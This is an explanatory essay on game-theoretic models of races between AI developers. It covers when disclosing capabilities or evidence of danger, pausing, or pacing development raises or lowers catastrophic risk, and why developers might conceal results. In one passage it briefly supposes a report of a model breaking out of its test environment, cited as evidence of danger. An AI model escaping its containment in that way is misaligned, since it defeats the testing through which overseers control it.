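# How AI developers' choices to share information or halt development affect catastrophic risk

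## What choices and what risk do the models describe?

An AI race is a competition between developers, whether companies or states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In most of their models, a developer gains profit or power by being ahead. Moving faster means giving up some safety, because the researchers, computers and time used to make a system safe could have been used to make it more capable. A disaster in these models would hurt every developer, including those that did not cause it.

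*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. The better performer is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it uses the technology without disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. The value of a rival's safe win depends on enmity, which is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, compared with winning safely itself. Cutting safety therefore raises a state's chance of winning, but also raises the chance of disaster if it wins. A state may well accept this tradeoff because it doesn't count its rival's losses.

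Developers in this position decide what to tell each other and whether to slow down. Real developers face both decisions. In late November 2026, leaders of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on frontier development, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### What a developer can disclose

"Openness" is too broad a word for this subject. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) lists openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argues that these have different strategic effects. For the models of racing, we need to separate only four things.

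A developer might disclose its capability level, for example the test scores of an unreleased system, which shows a rival where it stands but reveals little about how to catch up. Capability findings are the algorithms, code and training methods behind those scores, which a rival can use to catch up. Safety findings are techniques that make a system less likely to do harm. Evidence of danger is a test result or an accident suggesting that the technology is riskier than people thought. It gives a rival reason to revise its estimate of the risk, but does not show how to make a system more capable or safer.

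Bostrom judges openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good, but is more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so the gaps between them shrink. A leader with a close rival may then be unable to pause without giving up the lead. In practice, these kinds of information overlap. A report that a model broke out of its test environment is evidence of danger, but rivals also learn from it that somebody has a model able to do that.

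### Stopping, pausing and pacing

Halting, or ceasing to advance capabilities, also covers several different acts. One is stopping, which means halting for good. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game in which two firms advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it already has.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model by the same economists, includes both pausing, a halt that a developer can reverse at any time, and pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Suppose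 the threshold rises at 0.4 a year. A firm that starts level with it and races for a year ends up 0.6 above it, and must then pause for a year and a half before safety catches up. A firm that starts at the same point and paces moves at 0.4 throughout and never rises above the threshold.

A developer that pauses can threaten to resume development if its rival stops cooperating. This gives the rival a reason to keep cooperating, but it also makes the pause a weaker commitment than a permanent halt, after which the developer can no longer make that threat.

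### Conditions and choices

A modeller can either fix any of these decisions as a condition of the game or let the players decide, which makes the decision an endogenous choice.

Emery-Xu and colleagues fix what each state knows in their model of a race, then compare the risk of disaster under three conditions: neither state knows any capability level, each knows only its own, or both levels are public. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the same three conditions in the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, on which they build. The comparison is useful to someone who could impose one of these conditions, such as a government considering compulsory reporting, but it does not show what developers would reveal voluntarily.

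Even if public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk of disaster on average, a particular developer may still prefer secrecy, because revealing its own capabilities would spur a rival on or show how weak it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples of both secrecy and display. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities missing from most maps, whereas they read the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as demonstrations that could deter a rival. Where disclosure is voluntary, a rival can also draw conclusions from silence, which cannot happen in a model where the modeller decides what developers know about each other.

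Bostrom makes the same distinction when asking whether openness speeds up research. A general rule of openness could weaken every firm's incentive to invest, because no firm could keep the profits from its ideas. One laboratory's own decision to publish does not weaken the others' incentives, so it is more likely to speed progress.

Some models make disclosure a choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori's 2008 model of arming, in which states prefer to keep their capabilities private to get a better bargain, even when this raises the risk of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives players a device for committing to reveal private information if certain conditions are met, and proves that under suitable assumptions this can remove the waste that secrecy causes. AI developers would still have to build such a device.

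### What counts as an equilibrium

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium. The basic kind is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather be together than apart. If both go to the first shop, neither wants to leave alone, and the same holds for the second. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one will occur. An equilibrium also need not be a good outcome, since an arms race can be stable even if it ruins both sides.

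Private information, which one player has and the others lack, complicates this. A developer that does not know its rival's capability cannot work out the best reply to it. Instead it has beliefs about how capable the rival might be, and about what a rival of each sort would do. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every player's plan does best on average, given those beliefs and the others' plans. The plan has to cover every case: *if my capability turns out to be high, I will spend this much on safety; if low, this much.*

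In games played over time, a plan also covers what to do after every possible turn of events. Economists usually require more than a Nash equilibrium in these games. The plan must still be the best one at each point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. This requirement, called subgame perfection, rules out bluffs. For example, a developer can't deter a rival from breaking a pause by threatening to race forever if the developer would prefer not to follow through when the time came. In the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on a simpler class, Markov perfect equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capability levels and the safety threshold. A past breach therefore affects how fast firms go only through the lead it created.

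### The risk, per month and per step

When disaster can strike at any moment, modellers describe the danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of avoiding disaster that year is e^(−0.12), or about 0.89, so the probability of disaster is about 11 percent. This probability is below 12 percent because disaster can strike in a later month only if it has not struck already. The difference is large over longer periods. Ten years at the same rate give a cumulative hazard of 1.2 and a probability of disaster of about 70 percent.

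The source of a hazard matters at least as much as its size. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, such as having a powerful model in use, and grows the longer that condition lasts. A *step risk*, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

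Much of the disagreement about whether halting helps comes from different assumptions about the source of the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, all the danger comes from development, so the risk ends as soon as both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the safety threshold, so firms that pause too late remain at risk until safety catches up. Gan includes both sources. During a pause, the risk from development (the step hazard) disappears, while the risk from the level already reached (the state hazard) continues but shrinks as safety research accumulates.

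Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take this point furthest. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology and is never zero, freezing technology at today's level makes disaster certain in the long run. Moving faster can only help, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. Their argument assumes that protective and dangerous technologies all speed up together, which isn't the case when an AI developer races ahead of safety research. They also find that the argument need not hold for transition risk, where the danger comes from introducing each new technology. If each introduction carries a fixed risk, bringing it forward doesn't change that risk, but permanently halting development avoids the risk from any further introductions.

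A made-up example shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose existing systems carry a hazard of 1 percent a month, and the next step carries a one-off 30 percent chance of disaster, which a year of safety work would cut to 10 percent. A developer that takes the step now survives it with probability 0.70. One that pauses for a year first must survive both the year (0.89) and the step (0.90), a combined probability of about 0.80, so pausing is safer. If existing systems instead carry a hazard of 3 percent a month, the probability of surviving both the pause and the step falls to about 0.63, so taking the step immediately is safer.

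### A two-developer example

In the simplest model, two developers each decide once, at the same time, whether to halt or race. If both halt, each gets 40. If both race, each gets 50, since both have better technology to sell. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. But if either races, disaster strikes with probability p and leaves both with nothing, so every expected payoff except the 40s is multiplied by 1 − p. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the row developer's first.

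| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer halts** | 40, 40 | 10(1 − p), 80(1 − p) |
| **Developer races** | 80(1 − p), 10(1 − p) | 50(1 − p), 50(1 − p) |

If a developer's rival is racing, the developer gets 50(1 − p) from racing and 10(1 − p) from halting, so it should race unless disaster is certain. The rival has already created all of the danger, so halting alone would give up profit without reducing the risk. *Racing to Ruin* also assumes that only the more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard.

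If its rival halts, a developer gets 80(1 − p) from racing and 40 from halting. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5. If both race, each gets 50(1 − p). At p = 0.2, this equals the 40 that each gets if both halt. These two thresholds divide the table into three games.

When p is below 0.2, both sides do better if they both race than if they both halt. At p = 0.1, each gets 45 from a mutual race and 40 from a mutual halt, so they have no reason to negotiate a halt, even though the rest of the world may object to a 10 percent chance of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls this ordering of payoffs Deadlock. In that experiment's race game, mutual safety gives higher payoffs than mutual racing once the maximum accumulated risk passes about 13 percent.

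When p is between 0.2 and 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both halted. At p = 0.4, they race and get 30 each, when they could have had 40 each by halting. Talking does not help much here, because even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise to halt does best by racing, which gets it 48.

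When p is above 0.5, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but may each be tempted to chase a hare instead. Each developer now halts if it expects the other to. At p = 0.6, racing against a rival that halts yields 32, less than the 40 from halting too. Mutual halting is therefore an equilibrium, but mutual racing, which yields 20 each, is still one as well. Halting has the higher expected payoff when a developer's confidence that its rival will halt exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is two thirds at p = 0.6 and a quarter at p = 0.8. Fudenberg and Koh describe the same change in their stopping game when the risk is high relative to the profit from continuing. A firm then wants to stop if and only if its rival does, so the problem becomes one of coordination.

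The payoffs are illustrative, so 0.2 and 0.5 are not estimates, and both thresholds change easily with the payoff for disaster. In the table, disaster leaves both developers with nothing, which may fit firms that count only their lost profits. If each instead lost 100, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at about p = 0.07 and the stag hunt at about 0.22. Roussel and colleagues, who hold the risk from racing at 15 percent and vary how bad a catastrophe would be, also find a region where each state pauses whatever the other does. The table has no such region because in it one developer racing creates as much risk as two.

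Even in this simple game, sharing information can affect whether developers halt. Suppose one developer finds evidence that p is 0.6, while its rival still believes 0.1 and will certainly race. The developer's best reply is to race too, for an expected payoff of 20. If it could convince the rival, both might halt and get 40 each, so it has a selfish reason to share the evidence. If evidence raised both estimates only from 0.1 to 0.4, racing would still be the better choice for each. A safety finding can even increase the risk of disaster. If two developers are halting at p = 0.6 and a new technique cuts p to 0.3, each now prefers to race. Their payoffs fall to 35 each, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30 percent.

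## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make a race more dangerous?

Capability information tells a developer how much safety it would have to give up to win, whereas evidence of danger can give two rivals a reason to halt together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) warned in *Racing to the Precipice* that capability information is itself hazardous. In their model, disaster is least likely when no developer knows anybody's capability, including its own. Ten years later, Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model and found that making capabilities public is often safer than leaving each developer to guess about its rival. Most of the disagreement stems from how reliably the best performer is assumed to win.

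### The original model

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Safety and payoffs work as they do in the later model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a developer with safety level s scores c − s and, if it wins, avoids disaster with probability s. Unlike in that later model, the highest score always wins. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to a developer, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 it is no better than a disaster.

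Full safety always lowers a developer's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. At µ = 2, the most capable possible developer leads the least capable by twice as much as any developer could gain by abandoning safety. When µ is close to 0, all developers are about equally capable, so corner-cutting determines who wins, and the only equilibrium has almost no safety.

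Suppose a developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε. If it would have won anyway, its expected payoff falls by ε, because its win is now that much more likely to end in disaster. The cut helps only if it changes who wins, in which case the developer gets about s from its own win instead of (1 − e)s from its rival's, a gain of es. In equilibrium, the expected loss equals the expected gain. What developers know matters because it affects how likely they think a small cut is to change the winner.

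**Nobody knows any capability.** All developers are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ. Setting es/µ equal to 1/n gives

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

**Each developer knows only its own capability.** In this equilibrium more capable developers always get higher scores, so a developer with capability x wins if the other n − 1 are all less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). A small cut lets it overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. The chance of that is ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′)µ^(n−1)], where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. (The faster it rises, the closer together the scores are, and the more rivals a small cut overtakes.) Balancing gain and cost gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution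 is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

until s reaches 1. Weak developers therefore cut corners and strong ones are more careful. Averaging over the winner's capability gives a risk of 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] otherwise.

**All capabilities are public.** Now only the gap Δ between the best developer and the second best matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second developer would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

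s = Δ/e,

which is the most safety the leader can choose without inviting a challenge. If Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe. The average risk is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] when µ is below e. When µ is larger, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n].

With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any capability, because each chooses s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/2. The more capable developer wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead, Δ, up to 1. The risk is the integral of (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 from Δ = 0 to Δ = 1, which is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

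Individual races can differ greatly from these averages. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25 percent. If it learns that the rival is at 1.3, it cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If it learns that the rival is at 0.3, it chooses full safety and the risk falls to zero. Publishing capabilities therefore replaces a moderate risk in every race with a severe risk in close races and little or none in lopsided ones. Whether this reduces risk overall depends on how often races are close and how much safety the leader gives up when they are.

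### When public information is safer even in the original model

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster.

| Developers | Enmity e | µ | No capability known | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the third row, public information is safer than private information, partly because lower enmity improves safety more when information is public. If two developers know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety at any given lead, from Δ to 2Δ, up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability, the same change raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. Lower enmity weakens a rival's motive to challenge the leader, but a developer that can't see its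 rival's capability can't take full advantage of this, because the rival might be just behind.

The effect of making capabilities public also depends on µ. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, even the strongest possible developer chooses a safety level of only 0.67 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and a quarter of races have a lead that large. The advantage of public information disappears as µ grows. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every developer to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, the danger comes from the top two developers being close, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

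For two developers with e = 0.5, public information becomes the more dangerous case once µ exceeds 5/3. More generally, if µ is at least e + 1, public information is riskier when µ exceeds [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this formula with (e + 1)³ instead of (e + 1)², but that would put the threshold at about 2.4 when e = 0.5, which is inconsistent with the second row of the table.

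So the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* overstates the paper's results when it claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The body of the paper notes the exception, and suggests encouraging developers to share information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret elsewhere. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout the model, but it includes ignorance of one's own capability, which is hard to bring about by policy. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended assuming such ignorance on the grounds that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. A developer that has since measured how its systems perform can't return to that ignorance. For a government considering whether to require disclosure, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns.

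The difference between those columns is also small compared with the effect of adding competitors. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two developers to five raises the risk under public information from 42 to 67 percent. With five developers, publishing or hiding capabilities changes the risk by only half a percentage point. The exception is under private information, where extra developers make the race slightly safer if capability matters enough, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two developers to 4.0 percent with five.

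### When the better performer can lose

In the original model the highest score always wins, even if it is higher by a hair. Two developers who know that they are level will therefore cut safety to zero, since any cut, however small, would otherwise decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that research works like this. They keep the same capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for two competitors, but let luck play a part. If the two performances (capability minus safety) are k₁ and k₂, the first competitor wins with probability

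exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The parameter m, called *decisiveness*, measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 2, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20.

The effect is easiest to see when two developers know that they are exactly level. Each has a one-half chance of winning, so if one cuts its safety by ε, the added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The cut also raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and a win is still worth es more than a loss. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), with a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, level rivals stay completely safe until m reaches about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20, compared with zero in the original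 model.

Luck therefore makes close races less dangerous, and these are the races in which public information does harm. If each developer knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak developers taking risks without knowing how capable their rivals are. As decisiveness (m) falls, their safety improves more slowly than that of developers who know they are in a close race. So when m is high, the harm from rivals discovering that they are close outweighs the benefit from others discovering that they are far apart, but when m is lower, the benefit is larger. Near m = 0, no developer cuts safety whether or not capabilities are public, so disclosure makes no difference.

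Emery-Xu and colleagues find that for µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information becomes riskier than private information at m = 6. The race is already very decisive at that point. The average gap in capability at this µ is 0.48, and a developer with that lead and the same safety level as its rival wins about 95 percent of the time. The added risk from public information disappears in the limit where the better performer always wins, where the original formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent whether capabilities are private or public. At these values, then, public information is more dangerous only when the race is highly but not perfectly decisive.

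Even with this change, complete ignorance is still never riskier than knowing only one's own capability, because a developer that does not know whether it is ahead or behind gains little on average from cutting corners.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude more strongly that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes close rivals unwilling to race to the bottom. They point out that leading AI laboratories publish capability results and still invest in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts. But publishing can leave a great deal of risk even when it is safer than secrecy. In their example, public information is the safer option at m = 5, yet two equally capable rivals each choose a safety level of 0.44, so the chance of disaster is 56 percent. The laboratories' behaviour could also have other causes, such as low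 enmity or customers who want reliable products.

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax a second assumption, that only the winner's safety matters. A losing developer might also run dangerous tests, so they model overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's level and 1 − γ on the loser's. This change makes the race more dangerous under all three conditions, but it does not support the original warning about information. Each developer now gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If nobody knows any capability and e = 0.9, giving winner and loser equal weight multiplies the formula for equilibrium safety by 0.55.

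### Who eases off?

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a laggard that learns it is far behind can still cut corners. This contradicts their explanation that disclosure helps partly because such a state gives up the race and develops safely. In the limit where the better performer always wins, a laggard facing a completely safe leader chooses a safety level of 1 − e, which is only 0.1 when e = 0.9. At m = 6, a laggard that is hopelessly far behind chooses about 0.27, less than the 0.37 it would choose if the two were level. It rarely wins, so it rarely suffers the consequences of cutting corners, which is its only way to improve its chances.

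When the leader knows that its rival is far behind, it eases off because it can be safe and still expect to win. Since the leader nearly always wins, the race as a whole is safe too. This fits the result of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Because the leader is the one that eases off, the benefit of revealing a wide gap depends on the laggard being unable to cause a disaster by itself. A government relying on this benefit would want to know whether the weaker developer's tests could do serious harm.

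### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with four cases from the Cold War and after, one for each combination of private or public information with a wide or narrow gap. In the race for intercontinental missiles, information was private and the United States believed it was far behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about how fast his factories were producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds as early as 1959. The Americans built quickly in response. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Honest disclosure might have prevented much of this buildup.

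The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, however, showed that knowing a rival's capabilities can speed up a race. It revealed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, sped up and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race with its rivals. But most countries without nuclear weapons, knowing how far behind they are, have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and not tried to catch up.

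The cases show that disclosure can have both effects, but not which is usually larger, because each case was chosen to illustrate one cell of a table. The missile case is about how many weapons a state built, while the model is about the probability that the winner's technology fails. Countries that joined the treaty mostly stayed out of the race, which no player in the model can do. Khrushchev's boast was false, so the missile case is as much an example of unreliable disclosure as of secrecy.

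The atomic bomb is more useful as an example of decisiveness changing during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942, British and American officials were much more confident that effort would bring success, and the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that public information is better when a field is new and that secrecy is safer in the final stages. A disclosure rule adopted while it helps could therefore still be in force once it does harm, and by then rivals will already know roughly where they stand.

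Nobody has measured m for AI, so Emery-Xu and colleagues use expectations of rapid progress as a sign of high decisiveness. This would put developers who expect powerful AI soon in the region where publishing is more dangerous. But the proxy is weak, because progress can be fast for the whole field while chance still determines which developer makes the next breakthrough.

### What a one-shot race leaves out

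Both models fix each developer's capability before the race starts. A developer that learns it is behind can give up safety, but it can't hire researchers, buy more computers or copy its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption for military races by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its budget by much. The assumption is harder to defend when competition goes on for years. If a published result leads a developer that is behind to invest more, a wide gap might narrow, and the reassurance from revealing it would be temporary.

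In the models, developers also choose their safety level only once. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the original paper, questions whether knowing one's *own* capability is dangerous, because a laboratory may invest much more in safety if its leaders come to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. The objection seems right to that extent, because a developer that knows its system is powerful may also discover that it is dangerous, and the models treat these two kinds of knowledge separately. Emery-Xu and colleagues support the objection indirectly by finding that, under all three information conditions, expected safety rises or stays the same when developers think a disaster would be worse. Evidence that a disaster would be worse than developers thought could therefore make a race safer even where news about capabilities would make it more dangerous.

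A single move also leaves no time for cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that a static race cannot raise questions about what developers observe or how they coordinate over time. In a longer race, a developer might slow down only if its rival does too, and it then needs a way to see what the rival is doing. Knowing that a rival is close could push a developer to race in the one-shot model but help both developers keep an agreement in a repeated one. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, internal capabilities can stay hidden until deployment, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

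Developers also cannot halt in either model. A developer that makes the most cautious choice, s = 1, is still racing, but with a lower score. This matters most for evenly matched rivals, who the models predict will cut safety when they learn each other's capabilities. If they could stop instead, they might conclude from the same information that neither is likely to win safely. Roussel and colleagues model a similar contest, with a known gap in capability, but give each state the option of a moratorium.

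Finally, the modeller imposes the same information conditions on every developer. Neither paper analyses a race in which one developer publishes and the other stays silent, or spying gives one side more information. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and espionage among the extensions their model needs. This gap matters because the developers with the most to gain from publishing may be those whose disclosures improve safety least. In the original model with e = 1, a leader far ahead of its rival would want the rival to know this, as would anyone else who wants a safe outcome. But a developer that is slightly behind can gain nothing by revealing how close it is, because the leader would respond by cutting safety, and the trailing developer's payoff is zero whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster.

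## Would developers disclose truthfully, and would rivals believe them?

A developer that is slightly behind gains nothing by publishing its capabilities, so it might stay silent if governments leave the choice to developers. Rivals can still draw conclusions from that silence if they know the developer could have proved how capable it is. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, mostly in markets where a seller knows more than a buyer.

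### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose each developer sells a system whose reliability is a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each developer knows its score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay whatever they expect the score to be. If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay 50, so any developer with a score above 50 would rather publish. Customers would then work out that the silent developers average only 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above zero publishes. Economists call the process *unravelling*.

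Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and wants to sell as much of it as possible. He can hold data back or be vague, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because the law forbids it. The buyer responds with extreme scepticism. For example, if the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

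In the proof, the salesman never leaves the buyer with a worse opinion of the product than full disclosure would, because he can always disclose everything. A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they must be right in every case, so nothing relevant stays hidden. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same result independently.

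If this argument carried over to AI, a government would only need to punish false statements, and developers would disclose everything else by themselves.

### What stops unravelling

The buyer in Milgrom's proof can verify even the statement "I have told you everything I know," but rivals and regulators usually can't. If they are unsure whether a developer has any evidence, its silence might mean only that it never ran the test. In the example above, suppose half the developers don't know their own score and customers can't tell which half. Customers then pay a silent developer about 41, and a developer that knows its score publishes only if it is higher than that. The same uncertainty also gives a developer a reason not to run a test whose result it might have to explain.

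Drawbacks to publishing have a similar effect. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. DiGiovanni and Clifton credit both exceptions to papers from the 1980s and add that disclosure can fail even when neither applies.

A developer might also publish real results selectively. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. The buyer isn't fooled, because the buyer knows how many pieces there are and assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. Milgrom suggested, but did not build, a model in which the buyer doesn't know the number of pieces. A rival reading about ten tests of a new AI system is often in that position, because it doesn't know whether the developer ran ten tests or two hundred.

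True statements can also steer people. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example with two players, A and B. A moves first and cautiously picks the branch with the best guaranteed payoff, which gives B a payoff of 2. If B truthfully commits beforehand to a particular reply on the other branch, that branch becomes safer for A, so A chooses it and B gets 3.

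Even in ordinary markets, unravelling is often incomplete. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a Columbia Law School blog article, cites a study by Luca and Smith in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. It also cites Bederson and colleagues, who found that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them. If the best and the worst both stay silent, an audience can't assume that anyone who stays silent is among the worst.

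Unravelling also depends on every sender wanting to look better, so that the audience knows which way to be suspicious. Racing developers don't share a single aim like this, since a laboratory may want investors to think it is far ahead and rivals to think it is not worth worrying about. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses senders who would rather not have the receiver know everything about them, such as a worker whose employer would use the knowledge to cut the worker's pay to the minimum. In some equilibria these senders are worse off than if they could prove nothing, because being able to prove something makes their silence suspicious. A reliable way to certify capabilities could therefore hurt some of the developers that use it.

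The last obstacle matters more for AI than for restaurants, because the proof may be worth stealing. The most convincing evidence that a model can find serious security flaws is a list of the flaws it found. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes the same problem for inventors, who cannot show an idea to a buyer without giving it away. Confidentiality agreements and patents help only after someone misuses the idea, and only if the inventor detects the misuse and wins a lawsuit.

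### Would developers vote for publicity?

We can work out whether developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model would want capabilities to be public. Suppose there are two developers, with e = 1 and µ = 2. A developer that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/2 and wins with probability x/2. It gains nothing if its rival wins, so its expected payoff is x²/4. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Averaged over the rival's possible capabilities, the developer's expected payoff is then the same x²/4 when x is at most 1, and x/2 − 1/4 when x is higher.

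The weaker half of developers are therefore indifferent between private and public information, and the stronger half lose (x − 1)²/4 when information is public. The most capable possible developer gets 1 under private information and 0.75 under public information. If developers who already knew their own capabilities voted on compulsory publication, none of them would gain from its passing. Public information also raises the risk of disaster here, so the option developers prefer happens to be the safer one.

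Every developer would also vote for publicity at e = 0.5 and µ = 1, where publicity *lowers* the risk. A developer's expected payoff under private information is then x²/2 + 1/6, and publicity raises it by at least 1/12 at every level of capability.

These calculations compare two rules that apply to every developer, and don't cover the case where one developer publishes alone. That developer would reveal its capability to its rival and learn nothing in return. Suppose, in the first example, that one developer has a capability of 1.2 and the other 1.0. With private information they choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.5, so the first wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the first had published its capability and kept the same safety level, the second could have won by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. A developer might therefore support a rule that applies to everyone and still refuse to publish first.

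Silence about capabilities also only buys time if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, deployment eventually reveals them.

### Why firms hide breakthroughs

Firms may also benefit from hiding research findings. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, show that a firm may keep a new method secret even when it could patent the method and charge its rival for using it. In their model, two firms race to develop a product, such as a vaccine, for a fixed prize. Each can build the product with existing technology or first look for a faster method.

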